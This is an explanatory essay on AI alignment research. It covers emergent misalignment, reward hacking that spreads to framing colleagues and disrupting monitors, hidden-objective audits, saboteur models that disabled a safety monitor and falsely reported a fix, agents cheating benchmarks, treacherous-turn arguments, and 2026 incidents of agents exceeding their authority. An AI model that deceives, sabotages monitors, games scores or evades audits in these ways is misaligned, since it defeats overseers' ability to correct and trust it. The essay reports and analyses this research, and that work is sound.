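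*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models, and raised the rate of misaligned answers to up to 62% by strengthening a single feature. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, training on bad advice leads the model to imitate a type of character from its pretraining text.

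Fine-tuning on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This may be because the flaw was a small, recent change to a model that had otherwise learned to behave well, so a few good examples could restore its earlier behavior. A flaw that developed throughout a long training process might be much harder to remove. The misaligned GPT-4o also clearly wasn't trying to avoid correction, since it suggested bank robbery to anyone who asked about money.

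Some of the measured rates may also be weaker evidence than they seem. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports an experiment that fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic or scatological preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% met the criteria for emergent misalignment, compared with 4.01% in earlier work that used explicitly misaligned code. The OpenAI experiments that found larger effects included comparison models trained on correct answers, so this criticism doesn't refute their results. But a rate of about 5% is weak evidence of malice unless harmless training of the same kind produces a clearly lower rate.

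### When cheating on tests spreads

AI companies wouldn't train a model on insecure code for long by accident, but models do learn reward hacking in ordinary training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this on Claude, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models.

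1. They told the models about three ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles. One method ends the program early with a signal that means "success". Another returns an object that claims to be equal to whatever answer the test expects.
2. They rewarded the models for passing tests on programming problems, where all three methods worked.
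3. They tested the models on unrelated questions and scenarios, such as an opportunity to frame a colleague or disrupt a monitor.

Comparison models had the same training on programming problems, but with the cheats disabled. In the version with prompts, the researchers told the models not to use the cheats, but the models learned to use them anyway in most runs. The table shows the runs in which models learned to cheat from the documents alone.

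| Model and run | Average misalignment | Frames a colleague | Disrupts a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The colleague scenario accounts for most of the increase in misalignment. The increase over the comparison model was statistically significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B comparison model had also drifted towards misalignment without any cheating. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models didn't fit the pattern. They never learned to cheat from the documents alone, and when the researchers added prompts, the larger model learned to cheat but became significantly less misaligned.

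The documents may also have caused some of the misalignment. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after the models were given the documents but before they were rewarded for cheating, whereas Anthropic had found no such increase.

One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed, in the hope that it won't associate cheating with being a bad or disobedient assistant. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on Olmo 7B, and their results were less clear than Anthropic's. The highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor occurred with inoculation prompts. However, they used a setting they later found tends to reduce misalignment, so this may not be a fair test.

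Cheating can therefore spread into worse behaviour under fairly realistic training, but nobody yet knows what determines when it will. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways to cheat in new environments, without becoming broadly misaligned. These mixed results are more useful to developers than a single striking demonstration would be, because developers need to know how likely the failure is in their own training.

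### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditing game tests whether people can find a flaw that someone else has planted. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for unnecessary decimal places. Next they trained it to prefer answers that exploited the biases, and it also began to exploit biases they had left out of this stage. Finally, they had Claude try to extract confessions and trained the model to resist. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when Claude already knew what the model was hiding.

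Two methods that had revealed information about the biases in the original model essentially failed on the rebuilt one. When Marks and colleagues had the original model write the user's side of a conversation, it revealed such information in 1.2% of samples. When they had it continue a text about an assistant, it did so in 11.4%. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature in the rebuilt model that became active when the model exploited a bias, but there were no competing teams this time, so it is unclear whether anyone who didn't know the secret would have understood what the feature meant.

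Anthropic later tested its own audit on models that made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem. An auditing program produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher correctly identified all five models within two hours.

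The program alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised the results. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 show clear sabotage, the average hardly changes, although a single one may be enough to identify the model as a saboteur. This finding about the audit is useful even if the saboteurs don't resemble a future AI. The successful identifications are harder to extend to a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

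*AuditBench* (2026) makes such comparisons on a larger scale, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. AI investigators did best with tools that helped them question a model, rather than tools for examining its internals.

That ranking could depend on how researchers planted the behaviours. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They retrained each one with the same rule, using pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples of the desired answer, which did less damage to the models' other abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words, became better at revealing the rule the more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved. In another set of 19 models, the tool also worked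 better on those that had kept more of their original abilities.

Damage can therefore make a planted flaw harder to find. Other training methods leave obvious traces of the planted subject in a model's internal activity, which makes the flaw unrealistically easy to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest mixing the flawed model's weights with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original + q × flawed.

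With q = 0.7, the new model keeps 70% of every change. Researchers can lower q until the model behaves normally in other respects, as long as it still shows the flaw.

### Agents that remove failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could, without much human help, find ways to remove ten flaws. The researchers chose flaws that ordinary models already have instead of planting them.

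| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
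| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score that a method closes, similar to the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of their scores on several benchmarks, which favours methods that help on all of them. A method that closes 0.5 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.08 on another has an ordinary average of 0.29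 but a geometric mean of only 0.2. If a method brings no improvement on any one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. When agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

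For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each researcher had at most eight hours and never saw a result, while the agents could test an idea, learn from it and try again, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which exaggerates how good it is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. This is the optimizer's curse again, and some agents tried to exploit it. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier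 score.

The current version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The limit to well-characterized failures matters because agents can't improve a score on a benchmark that doesn't exist. The paper warns that some failures may have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring, yet could become dangerous in stronger ones. Others may appear only over days of work, so each experiment would take far longer than the half hour of training the agents used.

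In another experiment, closer to the future case, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score, and the audit covers only these ten failures.

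### What removing a flaw can show

A small model that agrees with a user's mistake has probably learned that agreement tends to score well. It isn't agreeing to protect some other goal, so training on better answers can change the habit directly. With a deceptively aligned system, the same method might have nothing to correct, because the system could already give good answers during training. Removing ten simple habits is weak evidence about such a system, because each success depends on the model having no strategic reason for its behaviour.

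There are early hints of more complicated behaviour. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one misaligned model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act aligned. The effect was small, and they tested only two models. The model that resisted retraining in 2024 more clearly acted for a strategic reason.

Defenders of model organisms can accept all this and still argue that the experiments are worth doing. Even an artificial flaw can reveal a mechanism, as the work on personas did, and researchers can look for the same mechanism in models without planted flaws. The experiments can also rule out bad methods. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted flaws because researchers often don't know whether a natural model is misaligned, and showed that training a model to be more consistent can strengthen a flaw it already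 has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a case in which researchers penalised misaligned features during training, and the model learned a way around the penalty on its second pass through the data. The paper's own method, which completely blocks the relevant directions in the network, still worked after a second pass.

When a method is tested on a planted flaw, failure can be more informative than success. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on a future strategic flaw. If it would work on the future flaw, it has a 95% chance of removing the planted one. If it wouldn't, it still has a 70% chance, because the planted flaw is easier to remove. Success on the planted flaw then raises the method's chance of working on the future flaw only to 58%, but failure lowers it to 14%.

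This argument assumes that good methods rarely fail on model organisms. If researchers have damaged the model so badly that a good method succeeds only 75% of the time, success raises the chance that the method is good to 52% and failure lowers it to 45%, so researchers learn very little either way. The logit lens results suggest that this can happen. Most of the earlier studies that Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed didn't fully check whether planting the flaw had harmed the model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

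## Whether problems appear early enough to learn from

Experiments on flawed models help only if future systems are similar enough for the lessons to carry over. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, developers can find out where their methods fail on one generation of systems and improve them before the next. If they become dangerous suddenly, methods that worked on every earlier system will get their first real test on a system that nobody can correct.

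### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is solvable in principle. In MIRI's edition of his list, he guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks they could work out those ideas themselves with a century and unlimited retries, but that they have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system so intelligent that a failure would kill everyone.

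Weaker systems can teach researchers a lot before then, but he gives several reasons why the lessons might not apply to more capable ones. Developers can't train a system on actions that would kill the people scoring it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour extends to dangerous ones. They also can't let a system fail a thousand times at a huge real-world project, so it has to apply what it learned from smaller tasks. A more intelligent system will have new options and probably new ways of thinking, so a problem fixed in a weaker system may come back. Some problems may first appear when a system is already dangerous. For example, nobody can observe what a system does with a real opportunity to replace its programmers until it has one.

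Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, develop this last point in "A Closer Look at Before and After", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "After" is when it could. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. This isn't a very good test, because the townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up or deny him the job, whereas a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament.

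Researchers could try to improve the test by convincing a weak AI that it has a chance to seize power, then training it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled. Hearing that you have a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. To predict how an AI with a real opportunity would act from how an AI with a fake one acted, researchers need a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become smarter. The first test of that theory would come when the opportunity was real. If Anyone Builds It compares this problem to the limits of Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in many fields but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

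The argument shows that some difference between the test and the real case will remain, but not how much it matters. If Bob started taking bribes as mock dictator, you would have learned something important. The last system that couldn't take over might be very similar to the first one that could. In the earlier example, a system with an 80% chance of getting away with misconduct behaves well, and one with a 95% chance misbehaves. Researchers who had studied the first system closely would know a great deal about the second, though they would have to have learned it from something other than the first system's behaviour.

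### Whether alignment would keep up with ability

The move from Before to After is more worrying if alignment carries over to new situations less easily than ability does, as Soares predicts in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point an AI will perform well far outside the conditions of its training and master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and thinks the AI's alignment will fail at the same time.

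He reasons that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons are useful for almost any task. Nothing similar pulls an AI's goals towards ours, since an AI can reason equally well in pursuit of almost any goal. Better reasoning may also undo earlier safety training. For example, an AI that learned to accept being shut down may later work out that a shutdown would stop it achieving its goals.

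Soares supports this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to leave descendants. The difference hardly mattered until humans could reason about reproduction in the abstract and invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Humans also overtook chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains, so a sharp left turn could happen through self-modification but doesn't require it.

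Commenters under the post questioned the comparison with evolution. One pointed out that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between AI and evolution, so the example of humans doesn't show which proposals will fail. They also asked why an AI couldn't become very good at science well before it became good at pursuing goals and avoiding shutdown. If it did, developers would have time to use it for alignment research. Another commenter noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, while some AI designs learn a model of the world and a reward function separately and can test a plan in imagined situations before acting. They expected alignment to carry over better in such designs, but not nearly well enough to solve the problem.

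Soares gives a good reason to doubt that goals improve automatically along with intelligence, but less reason to think that the failure will be sudden. He also admits that most of the warning he expected had already arrived when he wrote the post, so people who were sceptical then would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't say which ones. That makes it hard to count the large gains in ability since the post as evidence for or against him.

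### The case for gradual change

Christiano is more optimistic about what researchers can learn in advance. In late 2022 he argued that they could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became catastrophic and measure whether their remedies worked. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that they could study it the same way.

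Christiano also described how researchers could study a sudden change in behavior. Suppose an overseer corrects an AI whenever it tries to cheat, but a smarter AI could incapacitate the overseer. If AIs behave well until they are smart enough to incapacitate the overseer, and then do so without any earlier failed attempts, researchers will have produced a treacherous turn on a small and safe scale. Christiano expected evidence like this to persuade the leading companies to slow down. He acknowledged that it might not be enough, because the problem could be widely known and still hard to fix, or because developers might tune their methods to human-level overseers and see them fail just above that level.

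The reply about fake opportunities applies to this experiment too, but researchers could repeat it with overseers of many different strengths. If AIs always switched when overpowering the overseer became worthwhile, that would be better evidence about the next case than the result of a single staged opportunity.

Google DeepMind bases much of its safety plan on the assumption that AI will improve gradually. The company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The paper concludes that developers can test their approach repeatedly and discover mistaken assumptions as capabilities improve, and that the approach only has to work for the next several increases in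 scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems.

The assumption doesn't limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and speed it up enormously. Suppose safety researchers need three months to study each generation of models and fix the problems they find. If a new generation arrives every year, they have nine months to spare. If automated research produces a new generation every two weeks, six more will arrive before they finish studying the first and fixing its problems, even if each is only slightly better than the last. Shah and colleagues therefore expect that AI may have to do more of the safety work.

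The plan also covers only systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence to future work, so it doesn't really contradict Yudkowsky on superintelligence. Goal drift is one of the main worries about self-modification, so the continuity assumption alone doesn't show that developers would notice that problem in time.

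In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, said he thought it unlikely that a new model would be much more capable than expected, because progress had been fairly smooth. But he said that a model's tendency to do bad things could change significantly from one version to the next, since it depends on details of the later stages of training, where small changes can have large effects. A developer who relies on a model not having bad tendencies therefore has to test each version.

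According to the summary published with the interview, Shah also accepts some risk that alignment will fail to carry over when AIs become powerful enough to take over. He thinks researchers can still make progress now on the underlying problems, such as overseeing superhuman systems and understanding what happens inside them. His remaining disagreement with people who expect a break is about how large that risk is and how much of it earlier work can remove.

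*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a 2022 survey of eight DeepMind researchers' personal views on Yudkowsky's list, found a similar pattern. His claim that some problems first appear only in dangerous situations was among the points they agreed with most. His closely related claim that many problems don't appear naturally below some level of intelligence was among the most controversial, as was his claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

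In the comments, one researcher called the point about dangerous situations "misleadingly true", because researchers could create analogous examples before the first critical attempt. On the more controversial point, one researcher expected many problems to appear early and many others late, while another mostly disagreed with the point because demonstrations would be possible. The group noted that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied. It also listed open questions that divided its members, including whether capabilities would increase smoothly and whether AI would become useful for alignment before or after it became capable of advanced deception. By 2026, AI agents had become useful for some alignment research, and models had shown some forms of deception.

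### When more optimisation makes things worse

Some problems follow a measurable curve. Developers often search for answers that score highly with a reward model, which predicts human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this search can go before the answers get worse. Because human judgements are expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. It trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons.

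In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger n means a harder search. Gao and colleagues measured its effect by the KL divergence, a number that shows how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n, the formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of this number, the true score is about

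R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a reflects how quickly the search helps at first and b how strongly the proxy's errors hurt later. The score is highest at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 (values chosen only for illustration):

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
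| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Someone who stopped at ten answers would have seen only improvement, but could still have predicted the decline. In the formula, R divided by d falls in a straight line as d increases. It is 0.80 when d is 0.80 and 0.70 when d is 1.18, so b is about 0.25, a is about 1, and the peak is at d = 2. Real measurements contain errors, so two points would not be enough in practice. But Gao and colleagues chose their formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

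This is good evidence for gradual change in one kind of failure. The damage also shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. When Gao and colleagues optimised a larger language model against the same proxy, it gained less than a smaller one but didn't exploit the proxy any more. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model instead of selecting among its answers, followed a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(a − b·ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

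Newer work is less encouraging about how much human judgement the search requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that in a simplified model the possible improvement grows no faster than the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, whichever is smaller. To make use of twice the divergence, developers need to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. Developers can therefore anticipate the limit, but raising it soon requires far more comparisons.

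Both sets of experiments use another reward model's scores as the truth, so they don't measure what happens when people approve of the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may stop holding once models can. This is the case that worries Yudkowsky, and a smooth curve from weaker models can't rule it out.

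### Sudden shifts in small agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that reward hacking can also begin abruptly. They trained agents of different sizes in four simulations, using nine rewards that differed from what the designers wanted. More capable agents got a lower true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

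In one simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a busy road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents merged normally, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that traffic on the main road never had to slow down. Stopping can earn a higher reward than merging, even though the stopped car never completes its journey. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven travel at 26. If it never moves, the average is (10 × 30 + 0)/11, or about 27.3.

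There is hardly any middle ground between merging and staying put, so a small increase in ability can produce a large change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends won't catch every instance of reward hacking, and they propose building detectors that compare a new agent with a trusted one.

The results were mixed. In a version of the Atari game Riverraid, the designers rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents generally did better at this and also scored more points in the real game. In a simulation of COVID policy, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward included the political cost of acting before the danger was visible, but some people would call it good policy. The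 agents were also small enough for researchers to retrain many times, which makes a sudden failure easy to study once it has happened. Developers lose that advantage only when the first failure does irreversible damage.

### Whether jumps in ability are real

Language models sometimes seem to gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, developers may not have time to prepare.

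Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute. An all-or-nothing score can jump while an underlying measure, such as the probability of each part of the answer, improves smoothly. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, and each digit has the same independent chance of being right.

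| Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Counting correct digits would show steady progress, while grading only complete answers would show almost no ability until about 80% of the digits were correct, then rapid improvement.

This helps with forecasting, but it doesn't make the jump harmless. If an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, the right-hand column shows how dangerous the model is. Developers could use the smoother trend as a warning only if they knew which steps to measure and could measure each one separately.

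Some jumps also remain when researchers change the measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. Models of the same size, trained on the same data, tended to split into a group that learned to handle longer numbers and a group that didn't, depending on the random numbers used at the start of training. The two groups were still visible on a continuous measure of error.

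Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers 80 times and trained it each time on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models didn't even learn to answer in the right format. At 10%, some did and others didn't, and above 20%, all 80 did.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the chance of a sudden breakthrough rises gradually with model size. This matters for companies that can afford to train only one model at the largest size. If a dangerous ability appears in 10% of training runs at a given size, a single run has a 90% chance of not showing it. The developer may then conclude that models of that size are safe, and be surprised by the next one.

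Some abilities may also have a true minimum model size. Zhao and colleagues found that no model with only one or two layers learned to add the longer numbers, while some with three layers did. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without enough layers. These results show that a better measure won't remove every jump, but because the tasks are simple and artificial, they don't show that the abilities people worry about have sharp minimum sizes.

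Abilities can also change without new training. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A developer could therefore test a model, release it, and later find that it can do much more than the tests showed.

Researchers may eventually be able to forecast some jumps in ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint on small models, describes a signal inside the network that appeared before an ability did and predicted when the ability would arrive. In one test, the simplest version of the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the researchers had made the ability impossible to learn, while a rule that combined more information gave none. The method requires knowing in advance which ability to look for, and the preprint doesn't test it on a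 model near the current frontier.

### Whether small steps make oversight safer

If progress is gradual, developers could use each trusted system to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Engels calls this nested scalable oversight and calculates when it helps. The overseer wins a single contest with probability

1/(1 + 10^(g/400)),

where g is the stronger system's lead in Elo points at that particular task. For the whole chain to work, the overseer has to win at every step.

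Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. The task may favour the overseer, for example because hiding a flaw is harder than finding it. The table gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

| Advantage the task gives the overseer | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
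|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but they also add chances to fail. If the task doesn't favour the overseer, dividing the jump into steps makes the result worse. For this plan, developers therefore need tasks where overseeing is easier than evading oversight, as well as gradual progress. They also need a way to recover if a step fails, which this calculation leaves out.

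The games that Engels studied differed in whether general ability helped the deceiver or the overseer more. In the debate game, more capable models were better judges, but they weren't noticeably better at misleading the judge. In a game where one model hides a harmful function in a program and another looks for it, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender. Smarter attackers were more likely to write changes that worked, but they didn't hide them better. Since these models were following instructions to play a game, the results are weak evidence of how hard a system would try to evade oversight for its own reasons.

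### What the events of 2026 add

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope on real systems, including in cases Anthropic disclosed on US government websites. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model after alignment tests.

People who expect gradual change can point out that these problems appeared before AI was able to take over. Developers discovered and investigated them, then changed their plans, and OpenAI had a warning from its tests before the public release. This is roughly the process that Christiano and Shah describe. The improvement across recent Claude models in Anthropic's sandbox tests also fits the expectation of gradual change.

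People who expect a break can reply that somebody noticed all of these failures. Correcting them shows that developers can deal with clumsy or impulsive misconduct, but it doesn't test their methods on a system that waits to misbehave until it can succeed. The model that did best in the sandbox was also one of the two that most often suspected it was being tested.

The shelved model partly supports both sides. The tests worked, but OpenAI found out that the model wasn't fit to release only after training it. This fits Shah's view that a model's tendencies can change significantly between versions even while its abilities improve smoothly.

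The incidents weaken the claim that alignment problems will stay invisible until AI is superintelligent. They are much weaker evidence about the first critical attempt, because none of these systems had a real opportunity to take over. Developers could make later incidents more informative if, before testing each new model, they published a forecast of how often it will exceed its authority. Accurate forecasts over several generations would show that this tendency changes predictably, at least among systems that don't hide it. If the forecasts were often badly wrong, developers would have much less reason to rely on lessons from one model to make the next one safe.
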